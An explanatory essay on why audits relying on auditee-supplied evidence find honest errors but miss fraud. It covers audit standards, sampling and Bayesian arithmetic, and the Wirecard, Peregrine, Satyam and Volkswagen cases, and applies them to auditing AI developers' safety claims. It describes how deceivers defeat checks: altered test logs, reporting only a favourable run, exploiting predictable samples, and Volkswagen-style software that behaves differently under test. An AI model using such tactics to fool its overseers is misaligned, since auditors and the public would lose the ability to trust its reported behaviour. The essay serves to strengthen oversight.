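# Deception and honest error in third-party audits: why low-cost checks miss fraud, and what this means for auditing AI developers

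## How does fraud differ from error in an audit?

An audit is an independent examination of information that an organisation has produced about itself. The most developed kind is the audit of a company's financial statements, which has detailed written standards and a long record of past failures to learn from. Outside assessors now also check some of the claims that companies developing the most capable AI systems make about how their models behave in safety tests and how well their safeguards work. In both cases, the information can be false because somebody made a mistake, which auditors call error, or because somebody set out to mislead, which they call fraud. Auditors are much better at finding error than fraud.

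Suppose an AI company tells its auditor that a new model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests in a safety test, when it actually refused 71. In a case of error, an engineer attached the results for an earlier model, whose name is still in the file's header. The original log of the test is still on a server, unaltered, and the engineer will fetch it when asked. In a case of fraud, a manager saw the true result a week before the auditor's visit, marked 27 of the failures as refusals, saved the log again under the old date, and told the one colleague who had seen the original what to say. The auditor receives the same number in both cases, but other records contradict it only in the case of error, because the manager who committed the fraud made them agree.

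### The terms

The false 98 is a misstatement in both versions. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), defines a misstatement as a difference between the amount or disclosure an organisation reported and the one the reporting rules required. Outside accounting, the term can easily be extended to any false, misleading or missing item in the information under audit, whatever its cause.

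Fraud differs from error in being intentional. The two standards that matter most here agree on this. ISA 240 (Revised), *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which says its standards are used in more than 130 jurisdictions. *AS 2401* comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. Neither board asks auditors to decide whether somebody committed fraud in the legal sense, which is a question for courts and regulators.

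A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of people who rely on the information. Reporting 98 refusals instead of 97 would probably not affect a decision to release the model, but reporting 98 instead of 71 might. However, the IAASB ordinarily treats fraud by senior management as material whatever the amount, because it casts doubt on the people in charge of the organisation's controls. Changing 97 to 98 would therefore be a serious finding if a senior manager did it on purpose, but not if a typist did it by mistake.

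Audit evidence is the information from which the auditor draws conclusions. Its quality depends on its relevance and reliability, and reliability depends on the source. IFAC warns that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence, which matters a great deal when somebody is lying. In the case of the altered log, fifty more documents from the same manager's folder would add almost nothing. Independent evidence reaches the auditor by a route that the auditee (the organisation under audit) does not control. The standard example is a letter that a bank sends straight to the auditor. An auditor's own rerun of the safety test would also qualify, provided that the company did not help choose which model the auditor received.

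A written representation is a formal statement by the auditee that something is true. Contracts for AI evaluations sometimes call it an attestation. Under ISA 240 (Revised), the auditor must obtain several from management. In one of them, managers state that they have disclosed what they know of any fraud or suspected fraud, including allegations from employees, former employees, analysts or regulators. Signing makes managers responsible for the statement, and reading it carefully may remind an honest manager of something. But the auditee is still the source of the evidence, and a manager who has altered a log will also sign a false statement.

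### Assurance and audit risk

Auditors offer assurance, a degree of confidence in a conclusion, rather than certifying that information is true. The degree depends on the work they do. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, since most audit evidence is, in IFAC's phrase, "persuasive rather than conclusive". Limited assurance is lower and rests on less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures. An auditor who gives it typically reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies. The lower levels rely more on the company's own information, so they are better suited to detecting errors than fraud. Only the highest level claims to rule out material deception.

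Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on information that is materially false. The PCAOB, in *AS 1101*, builds it from three parts. Inherent risk is how prone a claim is to a material misstatement before anybody checks it. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks let the misstatement through. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. *AS 1101* goes no further than to call audit risk a function of these, but an appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, multiplies them:

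audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In one of the appendix's cases, inherent risk is at its maximum of 100%, controls catch half of the misstatements, and an audit test misses one in ten of the rest. The product is 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If the auditor cannot trust the controls at all, control risk rises to 100%, and the test can miss no more than one in twenty misstatements to keep the product at 5%.

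In the case of the mislabelled file, suppose a second engineer reads every report before it leaves the company and catches half of such slips, and the auditor's comparison of the report with the log misses one in ten of the rest. The risk is 5%. With the altered log, the auditor does the same work, but the manager is the second engineer's boss and approves the report, so control risk is 100%. The same person has now written both the report and the log, so they will nearly always match, and we can assume a 90% chance that the auditor misses the fraud. The product is 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.9, or 90%, eighteen times as high. The 90% miss rate is invented, but a test that depends on a record the deceiver controls will have a miss rate about that high.

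The PCAOB does not present the multiplication as a complete formula, and fraud violates two of its simplifying assumptions. It treats the component risks as independent, but a manager can defeat both the control and the test in a single act. A footnote also treats every risk that does not come from sampling as negligible, including the risk that an auditor examines a false document and fails to recognise it, which is exactly what a competent forger is trying to achieve. IFAC calls risk assessment a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. The model is useful for deciding where to test harder, but close to worthless as an estimate of the chance of undetected fraud.

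### What auditors undertake to do about fraud

ISA 240 and AS 2401 both require the auditor to plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The required level of assurance is the same for both, but the IAASB states that the risk of missing a material misstatement is higher for fraud, and the PCAOB states that procedures "effective for detecting an error may be ineffective for detecting fraud". The boards explain that people who commit fraud forge documents, leave transactions out of the books and lie to the auditor. The PCAOB adds that an audit rarely involves authenticating documents, which auditors are not trained to do.

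To narrow the difference, the boards require some work that would make little sense if everyone were honest. The IAASB requires auditors to make what they test, and when, partly unpredictable. They must test journal entries, the individual items in the books, even when they judge the risk that managers have overridden the controls to be low, and they must get evidence that they have all the entries. If a large transaction looks unusual, they must ask whether it makes business sense. The PCAOB's examples include counting the stock on a day when nobody expects it, opening the boxes, and looking for stacks of goods with a hollow middle.

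The revised ISA 240 is not yet in force. It applies to audits of financial statements for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so companies that report by calendar year will first be audited under it for 2027. The FRC (*ISA (UK) 240*) and the AUASB (2025) have issued British and Australian versions with the same effective date. The PCAOB is considering whether AS 2401 needs revision.

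### Who is deceiving the auditor

Fraud by employees is easier for an auditor to detect than fraud by managers. If a junior engineer fakes a test result to meet a deadline, the company's managers are deceived along with the auditor. Their controls still help the auditor, and they will usually want to know about the fraud. They may, however, sign a false written representation in good faith.

In management fraud, the people with something to hide also run the controls, sign the representations and prepare the documents. The IAASB considers auditors more likely to miss management fraud than employee fraud, because managers can manipulate records themselves or override the controls that would stop anybody else. The PCAOB notes that managers can also order or persuade employees to help.

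Collusion makes both kinds harder to catch. Two people who tell the auditor the same false story appear to corroborate each other. If one of them works outside the company, even evidence that appears to be outside the auditee's control can be false. The PCAOB gives the example of a colluding third party who sends the auditor a false confirmation. In the safety test, the equivalent would be a testing contractor that confirms the 98 because it wants next year's contract.

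Fraud need not begin as a plan to deceive. The PCAOB observes that managers may tell themselves a misstatement is merely an aggressive reading of complicated rules, or that it is temporary and better results will soon correct it. Similar rationalisations are possible in a safety test. Someone has to decide whether a model has refused when it lectures the user and then partly answers, and a team under pressure can decide every such case in its own favour without anyone feeling dishonest. The IAASB acknowledges that when figures depend on judgment, auditors have difficulty telling whether a misstatement came from fraud or error, and they can only infer intent from the circumstances.

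Whether a misstatement is due to fraud or error affects the rest of the audit. The auditor can correct an error and check for others like it. If the misstatement is due to fraud, the auditor must reconsider, under ISA 240 (Revised), the reliability of management's representations and of the evidence already collected, because the person who falsified one item may have supplied many more.

#### Misleading by omission

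A company can commit fraud without making a false statement. Suppose it runs its safety test five times, scores about 71 in four of the runs and 98 in the other, and gives the auditor only the 98. The score is correct, the log is genuine and the model is the one named in the report, but anyone who takes the result to be typical will be badly wrong. The PCAOB counts intentionally omitting significant information as fraudulent reporting, along with falsifying records. The IAASB includes disclosures that managers have obscured as well as those they have left out.

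Checking each statement against its supporting record will not reveal the four missing runs, however careful the checker. The PCAOB notes that in ordinary bookkeeping, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from another source where the omitted items would appear. To find unrecorded debts, for instance, an auditor looks at the payments the company made after the end of the year. For the missing runs, an auditor might look at the bills for the computers they ran on. Even then, managers may fail to hand over complete information, on purpose or not, so the auditor "cannot be certain of the completeness of information", according to the British and Irish text of ISA 200 published by Chartered Accountants Ireland.

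### The expectation gap

When a company collapses and its accounts turn out to have been false, people want to know why the auditor did not notice. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what an auditor undertakes to do. This gap led to the revision of ISA 240. According to the IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), corporate scandals had raised questions about the auditor's role, and the board began by publishing a discussion paper on the gap.

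The profession replies that even a diligent audit has limits. Primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud lies with the organisation's managers and directors, and auditors cannot seize documents or interrogate anybody. Under ISA 200, as reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, the later discovery of a material misstatement does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards. That depends on whether the procedures, the evidence and the report were adequate in the circumstances. Some commenters on the draft of ISA 240 wanted the IAASB to go further and declare that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The board refused, reasoning that an auditor who must obtain reasonable assurance that there is no material fraud therefore has a duty to detect it.

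Critics answer that even a true account of an audit's limits can be used to excuse weak work. An auditor who expects to miss fraud may not look very hard for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission raises a similar concern in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, that auditors who lose their scepticism could be less likely to detect fraud and could end up neglecting their duty to the public.

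The IAASB partly addressed the criticism. The old ISA 240 described the auditor's duties and the limits of an audit in one paragraph. The new one separates them, puts the duties first, and states that the limits neither reduce the duties nor justify accepting unpersuasive evidence. Auditors must not design their tests in a way that favours evidence supporting management. They must find out how the company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one, and before finishing they must check whether the evidence addresses the fraud risks they identified. In reports on listed companies, significant matters related to fraud must now appear under a heading that clearly identifies them as such.

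The IAASB removed from ISA 240 a sentence that allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms and professional bodies objected that readers would take the deletion as a new duty to authenticate documents. Regulators thought the deletion did not go far enough, because the same idea remains in ISA 200, and the board left changing that standard to another project. The board also rejected a proposal that auditors adopt a "suspicious mindset", to avoid blurring the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one. Under the new text, auditors still do not have to design procedures to look for forgeries, but they must investigate when something makes them doubt a document. The revision therefore changes little for frauds that rely on documents convincing enough to raise no doubt.

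The critics are right on the narrower point that auditors can fairly cite the inherent limits of an audit only after using the checks available to them. That defense is strong if several managers conspired and a bank sent the auditor a false letter, but it doesn't apply if the auditor never wrote to the bank. The public sees the same clean report in both cases, and only an inspector with access to the auditor's working papers can tell which happened.

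## Why do low-cost checks find mistakes but miss concealment?

An auditor with a small budget will ask questions, collect signed statements, read the documents the company supplies, compare its figures with expected values, test its internal controls and examine a sample of its records. Most of these checks are good at finding mistakes, because people who make mistakes leave the evidence in place and will usually help the auditor look. Each check depends on that help in a different way, and someone who is hiding something can withhold it.

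### Questions and signed statements

Asking is the easiest check, but it works only if the person who answers knows the truth and is willing to tell it. When an auditor asks how the AI company got its 98 refusals, the engineer who attached the wrong file opens it, sees the older model's name and apologises. The manager who altered the log gives a false explanation, which he has had a week to prepare.

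According to the IAASB's revised ISA 240, questioning managers may produce useful information about fraud by employees but is unlikely to do so about fraud by managers. The board suggests also questioning people outside the finance department, in-house lawyers and whoever handles allegations of fraud, and it requires auditors to investigate when the answers conflict. It adds that questioning may work best as a discussion led by senior auditors, who can follow up on answers. A discussion costs little more than a questionnaire and is much harder to rehearse for. Even so, the SEC reports that PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who responded to a fraud risk only by asking questions.

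A long record of seemingly honest answers is weaker evidence of honesty than it appears. The old ISA 240 required auditors to stay sceptical notwithstanding their past experience of the managers' honesty. The IAASB's staff explain in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) that the board deleted this reference to past experience because it might undermine scepticism. The board wants auditors to start each audit with "a fresh pair of eyes". After ten years without apparent problems, an auditor may be dealing with an honest manager or with one who has lied successfully throughout, and the auditor's experience would have been much the same in either case.

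A written representation is a signed statement in which managers confirm what they have already told the auditor. It is weak evidence because nearly everyone signs. If every honest manager signs and so do 99 in 100 dishonest ones, a signature barely helps the auditor tell them apart, and the auditor learns much only from a refusal. Representations are not very good at finding mistakes either, because a manager who has not noticed a mistake will sincerely sign that there is none.

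### Supplied documents

When auditors check a sale, they may compare the invoice with the delivery note. This catches mistakes well because different people wrote the two documents for different purposes. If a clerk types 1,000 instead of 100 on the invoice, the delivery note will still show the 100 boxes that a warehouse worker counted onto the lorry. The check depends on this separation, and it fails if one person wrote or altered both documents.

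Russell Wasendorf, the owner of Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, got round this check with a scanner and Photoshop. According to farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, he personally received all the statements from the firm's bank and changed the numbers on them. In a note that Fox (2012) quotes in slides for Confirmation.com, an electronic bank confirmation company, he wrote that he made the counterfeits within a few hours and gave them to his accounting department. The accountants did not know the statements were false, so even careful bookkeeping produced books that agreed with them. The firm's 2011 accounts overstated its position by more than $215 million, according to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013). If the signed confession quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* is true, the forgery had by then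 gone on for almost 20 years.

Forgers sometimes make mistakes that an auditor can spot. The IAASB lists signs that should make an auditor doubt a document, such as serial numbers out of sequence, a font that differs from other documents from the same source, or an electronic file last edited after the company said it was final. An auditor who notices these signs is still finding errors, and a more careful forger makes fewer of them.

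### Comparison with expected figures

An auditor can sometimes find a mistake without checking individual transactions. If a company has 40 employees who earn about $60,000 each, its payroll should be about $2.4 million, and a recorded payroll of $3.1 million needs explaining. The PCAOB's *AS 2305* allows auditors to use such comparisons as evidence, on the premise that plausible relationships among data will continue unless there is a known reason for them to change. A comparison can even reveal problems that checking individual items would miss, such as the PCAOB's example of unauthorised wages, which may look normal one payment at a time but make the total too high for the number of staff. Those wages could easily be fraudulent, and the comparison can still reveal them if the thief can add names to the payroll but cannot change the headcount used in the comparison.

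A clerk who types an extra zero doesn't know what figure the auditor expects, but somebody who is inflating sales can guess it from last year's accounts and the budget, and can choose a number close enough that the auditor will accept it without investigating. Often the motive for the fraud is to reach the expected figure. If investors expect sales to grow by 10% and sales have actually fallen, a false report of 10% growth will match the auditor's expectation, whereas the true figure would have led the auditor to ask questions.

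The PCAOB also notes that managers who override controls can artificially change the relationships the auditor is analysing, so these comparisons alone are "not well suited to detecting fraud". An auditor can improve them by basing the expected figures on data the managers do not control. For example, the auditor might estimate a shop chain's sales from its floor area. Monthly or local figures are generally better than annual totals for the whole company, because differences are less likely to cancel out. If the auditor asks why refusals rose from 70 for the last model to 98 for this one, the manager will probably credit a new training method. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily corroborate such explanations, and without corroboration the check depends on the manager's word.

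### Tests of controls

To test a control, such as a second engineer's review of every test report, an auditor might pick 25 reports and look for evidence that the review took place. If all 25 have it, the auditor can rely on the control and do less work elsewhere.

This assumes that the company treats the reports the auditor didn't pick the same way as the ones the auditor did pick. That is reasonable for mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which report will contain one, and the reviewer reads them all in the same way. But a manager committing fraud knows which report is false and needs to bypass the review only once, so the other reports can have had genuine reviews.

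The IAASB notes that automated controls may reduce inadvertent error, but that managers may still override them, for example by changing the amounts that a system posts automatically. When information passes between systems electronically, the change may leave little or no visible trace.

### Samples

With samples, one can put numbers on the difference. Suppose a share p of a company's records are false and the auditor draws n of them at random. A single record is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one false record is therefore:

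1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough if the sample is a small part of the whole. Its result is the chance of finding a misstatement only if the auditor also recognises a false record on sight.

Suppose a company has 5,000 records, and 100 of them (2%) contain a mistake. An auditor who checks a random sample of 150 will miss every mistake with probability 0.98^150, or about 0.05, and so has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is efficient because reading only 3% of the records is very likely to show that something is wrong.

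Now suppose that all 5,000 records are sound except one, which somebody falsified because it was the only one that mattered. The chance that the sample of 150 includes it is 150/5,000, or 3%. If an auditor who examines the forgery detects it only one time in five, the overall chance of detection is 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6%. If the company left the record out of the set it handed over, the chance is zero.

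A larger budget would help much less with concealment than with mistakes. Reading all 5,000 records would take about 33 times as much work, and the auditor would still have only a 20% chance of exposing the forgery and no chance of finding the missing record.

Sampling can work well against a fraud that needs many false records. If the company falsified 100 records instead of one, the sample would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, the same as for the mistakes, though the auditor would still have to recognise that the record was false. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a large number of fictitious sales than a single false bank balance.

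All of these figures assume that the auditor chooses records at random and that the company can't tamper with them after learning which were chosen. Anyone who knows that the auditor always examines entries above $100,000 can make a false entry of $99,000. If an auditor sends a list of 150 records and allows a week to produce them, the company can use that week to repair them. Other kinds of test can also fail when they are predictable. Volkswagen's software, for example, reduced its diesel cars' emissions only during official testing. The IAASB suggests varying the sampling method as one remedy.

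Random selection doesn't help either if the list itself is incomplete. The IAASB notes that a full set of journal entries may include adjustments made directly to the reported totals. It also suggests that auditors extract data directly from the company's system where there is a risk of manipulation. This is safer than accepting a file exported by a manager, but it works only if the record was entered into the system.

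### What a clean result is worth

How reassured should one be when a check finds nothing? It depends on how likely a misstatement was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior probability, and on how often the check would have missed it. If the check never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

probability after a clean result = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

Suppose a check reveals 80% of material errors but only 10% of frauds, and that before the check the probability of a material error is 20% and the probability of a fraud is 2%. All four numbers are invented, and the 2% is held fixed, although a company that expects a weak check may be more willing to cheat. If the check finds nothing, the probability of a material error falls from 20% to 0.20 × 0.20 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 4.8%, while the probability of a fraud falls only from 2% to 0.02 × 0.90 / (0.018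 + 0.98), or about 1.8%.

The clean result has cut the chance of an error by about three quarters, but the chance of fraud by only about a tenth. The report is now much more trustworthy, but nearly all of the improvement concerns mistakes. A clean opinion is therefore only weak evidence that the company is honest.

The calculation assumes that error and fraud are independent. If careful fraudsters avoid ordinary mistakes, fraud can be slightly more common among the reports that pass the check than among all reports. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, 200 contain an error, a different 20 contain a fraud, and the other 780 are sound. The check flags 160 of the reports with errors and 2 of those with fraud, and passes the remaining 838. Of those, 40 contain an error (4.8%, down from 20%) and 18 contain a fraud (2.1%, up from 2%). The share of fraud rises because the check removes mostly reports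 with errors. The effect is small and depends on the assumptions, but it shows that a clean result can make error much less likely without making fraud less likely.

### Why more of the same evidence adds little

An obvious response to a weak check is to do more checks. If one check misses 90% of frauds, and ten others like it each miss 90% independently of the rest, it would seem that an auditor could simply accumulate them. The chance that two checks both miss a fraud is:

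P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If each check misses 90% of frauds and the checks fail for unrelated reasons, two checks together miss 81% of frauds and ten miss about 35%. But if the first check missed a fraud because the forged document was convincing, and the second check is a colleague reading the same document, the probability that the second also misses it is close to 1. When failures are correlated in this way, ten checks may catch hardly more frauds than one check would.

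The probabilities of fraud after clean results, shown below, are based on the 2% prior from above. I assume that the letter to the bank would reveal 80% of frauds, whether or not the documents are convincing.

| Checks that found nothing | Remaining probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| One document check | 1.8% |
| Ten document checks that fail together | 1.8% |
| Ten checks that fail independently | 0.7% |
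| One document check and one letter to the bank | 0.4% |

The failures of real checks are usually partly correlated. Even if ten weak checks failed independently, they would be worth less in this example than one good source that the company does not control.

The same problem can arise within a single sample. In the earlier example of a company with 100 forged records among 5,000, a sample of 150 would expose the fraud about 45% of the time if the auditor had a separate one-in-five chance of recognising each forgery. But if one person made all the forgeries to the same standard, the auditor may see through either all of them or none. If the chance of seeing through them all is one in five, the sample would expose the fraud only about 19% of the time.

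Satyam, an Indian computer services company, shows how evidence that looks varied can all come from the same source. The SEC (2011) alleged that former senior officials used false invoices and forged bank statements to overstate the company's revenue, income and cash by more than $1 billion over five years. An auditor could have matched the revenue to the invoices and the cash to the bank statements and found no contradiction. Confirmations from the banks should have provided independent evidence. But the SEC found that the auditors, from a group of firms known as PW India, "routinely relinquished control" of sending and receiving cash confirmations to their clients. Satyam's managers used the confirmations in their cover-up, according to the PCAOB (2011), so the confirmations were no more independent than the invoices and bank statements. The fraud went undetected until the former chairman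 confessed publicly in January 2009, according to the SEC.

An auditor should therefore ask how many people would have had to lie for all the evidence in a file to be false. If the answer is one, the amount of evidence doesn't matter. Sources that look separate may also share a weakness unrelated to lying, for instance if the same tired auditor reviews them all.

### Cost and design

A low-cost check here means one that relies mainly on questions, documents the auditee supplies, small samples or short tests agreed in advance. Such checks are weak mainly because the auditee controls the answers, the documents and the timing; a low price alone does not make a check weak.

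Asking a bank to confirm a company's balance costs very little. For cash held by a third party, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) requires the auditor to confirm the balance or get evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. When confirming a balance, the auditor must choose the items, send the request directly to the bank and receive the reply directly from it. A blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance, may be more reliable than one that states the company's figure and asks whether the bank agrees. If confirmation fails, the auditor may be able to look at the account on the bank's secure website. These rules apply to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The PCAOB adopted them partly because, as the SEC notes, regulators kept finding auditors who had not followed the existing rules on confirmations, including the duty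 to keep control of the process.

At Peregrine, Wasendorf rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and put its address on the forged statements in place of the bank's. Regulators took the address from the statements, so the requests they meant for the bank went to him, and he forged the replies, according to farmdoc daily. The CFTC found that he also deceived the firm's auditor with forged bank confirmations. Looking for signs of interception might not have helped the regulators much. One of the PCAOB's warning signs is a reply from a different address than the one on the request, and here both could have had the same false address. The auditor therefore has to get the address from a source other than the auditee.

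The deception lasted until the National Futures Association, Peregrine's regulator, switched from paper to electronic statements, and the firm collapsed in July 2012. The regulator still asked the same bank for much the same information, but Wasendorf could no longer intercept the exchange.

An auditor can check the AI company's safety test with similarly little effort by picking 20 of the 100 dangerous requests at random and putting them to the model. If the model really refused 98 of the 100 and always responds to a given request the same way, it will refuse at least 18 of the 20. If it refused only 71, it will refuse 17 or fewer about 97% of the time. The check takes minutes, and altering the log won't help the manager pass it unless the company also substitutes a safer model.

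A large team could spend months reading every document in a folder that a dishonest manager had prepared. The team would find nearly all of the honest mistakes, and the expense would make the review look thorough. But the review would be little better than a quick look at detecting a good forgery, and useless for detecting anything the manager had left out.

Low-cost audits tend to miss fraud because the cheapest evidence to collect is whatever the auditee hands over, but a small budget doesn't make this inevitable. An auditor who spends the same money on one direct question and one unannounced visit will learn less about mistakes and more about concealment, which is usually a good trade if fraud is the main worry.

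Some protection does cost money. A letter to a bank establishes what was in one account on one day, and the auditor can only write to banks that somebody has mentioned. Looking for undisclosed accounts, loans or side agreements is slow because the auditor has to work backwards from other records. For much of what happens inside a company, no outside party keeps its own record as a bank does, and the auditor may need specialists, or long access to the company's systems, to find evidence that managers could not have changed.

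A low-cost check may also require authority that the auditor lacks. Wasendorf resisted electronic confirmation and gave way only under pressure from the National Futures Association, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*. The article reports Confirmation.com's claim that its own system helped uncover the fraud, which may be partly promotional, but farmdoc daily also dates the end of the deception to the switch to electronic confirmation. An auditor without a regulator's backing can ask for the same access, but the client can refuse. The IAASB tells auditors that a client's refusal to let them contact an outside party may be a sign of fraud risk if the client gives no satisfactory reason.

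## Who uncovers fraud when the audit has missed it?

Wirecard, a German payments company, received clean audit opinions for years while reporting cash that probably never existed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test for years while exceeding the legal limits on the road. In both cases outsiders noticed first, because they asked about or measured something the official check left out.

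### Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants and belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It said that in some markets it worked through partner firms, which processed the payments and owed Wirecard most of the fees. Little of this money reached Wirecard's own accounts. The rest supposedly went into escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security in case the partners suffered losses.

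EY, Wirecard's auditor, accepted the trustee's confirmations of the account balances. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), each confirmation gave a total without listing any transactions. Whenever a new one arrived, Wirecard's accountants booked a lump sum to bring the account up to the confirmed balance. KPMG later found no discrepancies between the books and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY, because the accountants had taken the figures from the confirmations.

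For 2016 to 2018, these confirmations were the only support for about €1 billion of payments. Another €85 million had gone to accounts at Wirecard Bank, which could produce statements but was a Wirecard subsidiary. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the escrow money to confirm that the money was there. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

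Journalists at the same newspaper had by then spent years on the story, with help from whistleblowers inside the company. They obtained an internal spreadsheet that listed 34 customers of one partner firm and tried to contact those customers. Eight had shut down before the payments recorded next to their names, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of customers. KPMG asked for a list of the real customers behind the labels for 2016 to 2018 but never got one.

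#### What the special investigation could not verify

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to examine the allegations. KPMG wanted to trace individual payments to their origin, which an ordinary audit does not usually attempt. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff. Nearly all the documents it did provide were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. Wirecard also said it had no formal minutes of its meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but EY produced some minutes four days before the date of KPMG's report.

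The trustee had ended its contract in the last quarter of 2019 and, according to Wirecard, no longer answered enquiries. KPMG therefore never saw a bank statement for the escrow accounts covering the years it was investigating. It concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenue existed.

The escrow money had supposedly moved to two other banks, under a new trustee. KPMG received copies of statements from both banks that did not mention Wirecard. On March 4, 2020, an employee at a branch of one of the banks told KPMG that the balances belonged to Wirecard. EY then passed on scans of two letters, apparently from the two banks, that confirmed this. All this evidence agreed, apart from a €1,000 difference that somebody had explained. KPMG still wanted a direct reply from the department at each bank that handles such enquiries. None came, supposedly because of the coronavirus,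 and KPMG reported that it could not yet judge whether the letters were reliable.

KPMG was less cautious about a different test. Wirecard gave it more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and the totals differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%. KPMG therefore reported that it had no significant doubts so far about the data's authenticity, though it stressed that the work was unfinished. It had not yet checked the records with merchants or against bank payments, so the records and the statements could have come from the same source.

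The day after the report's date, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of falsified accounts. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and claimed that the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. It cited the trustee's confirmations as part of its evidence. KPMG had expressly declined to give any assurance on the accounts.

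#### What the banks said

In June 2020 the two banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands, told EY that the documents were fake and that Wirecard was not a client. On June 18, according to BTW Media, Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts. On June 22, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, Wirecard announced that the money was missing, and its board now thought the money had probably never existed. Three days later the company filed for insolvency.

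German investigators later found evidence that some of the documents given to KPMG were forged. *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022) reports that police traced papers about a €50 million payment, purportedly from an escrow account, to the company's former head of accounting. He allegedly forged them in early 2020, during KPMG's audit, and both KPMG and EY received them. Prosecutors charged him and two other executives, including former chief executive Markus Braun, who denied wrongdoing. A Munich court declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated the company's assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether the bank confirmations were forged.

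EY said in 2020 that it had been the target of an elaborate fraud involving several parties, of a kind that even a robust audit might miss. That defence is reasonable for the spring of 2020, when somebody was forging letters from banks, but poor for the earlier years, when EY had not checked with the bank. Investigators appointed by the German parliament concluded in 2021 that EY had overlooked signs of fraud and relied on managers' spoken assurances on important questions. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

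### Volkswagen

Volkswagen needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each diesel model it sold in the United States. To get one, it had to show in a laboratory test that the car met the emissions limits. During the test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. Every car goes through the same schedule, so the results are comparable, but manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like.

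Volkswagen wrote software that could recognise an emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On test rollers, for instance, a car can reach motorway speed without anybody turning the steering wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully, and at other times it reduced their effectiveness.

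This required no mistake by the laboratory. Its instruments were accurate, and the cars did emit that little during the test. An auditor who checked the laboratory's paperwork would have found it in order, and the cars would have passed every time the test was repeated.

#### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars sold in the United States emitted in ordinary driving. The council was not looking for fraud. It expected the cars to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, where diesel cars were known to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory.

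The engineers connected portable analysers to the exhaust pipes of three cars and drove them around California. They also drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. They reported in May 2014 that, on the road, a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens had met the limit when tested on rollers in a laboratory at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator.

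The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road except when climbing hills, so it was hard to blame the equipment or argue that no diesel could meet the limit in real traffic. The project cost well under $100,000, far less than Volkswagen later paid in fines and settlements.

#### The admission

CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the cars' software. In 2015 CARB tested recalled cars on the road, and on rollers with altered driving schedules that the software was less likely to recognise. Emissions were still too high, and Volkswagen offered more technical explanations.

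The regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it gave a satisfactory answer. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to a statement of facts. According to that statement, an employee told CARB in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions, that the cars treated emissions differently on rollers and on the road. On September 3 the company formally admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test.

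### What exposed the two companies

The evidence that exposed Wirecard and Volkswagen was simple. Journalists contacted customers, banks said whether they held an account, and engineers measured exhaust gas. None of this evidence depended on documents the company had prepared, and the official checks had covered the same subjects without collecting it.

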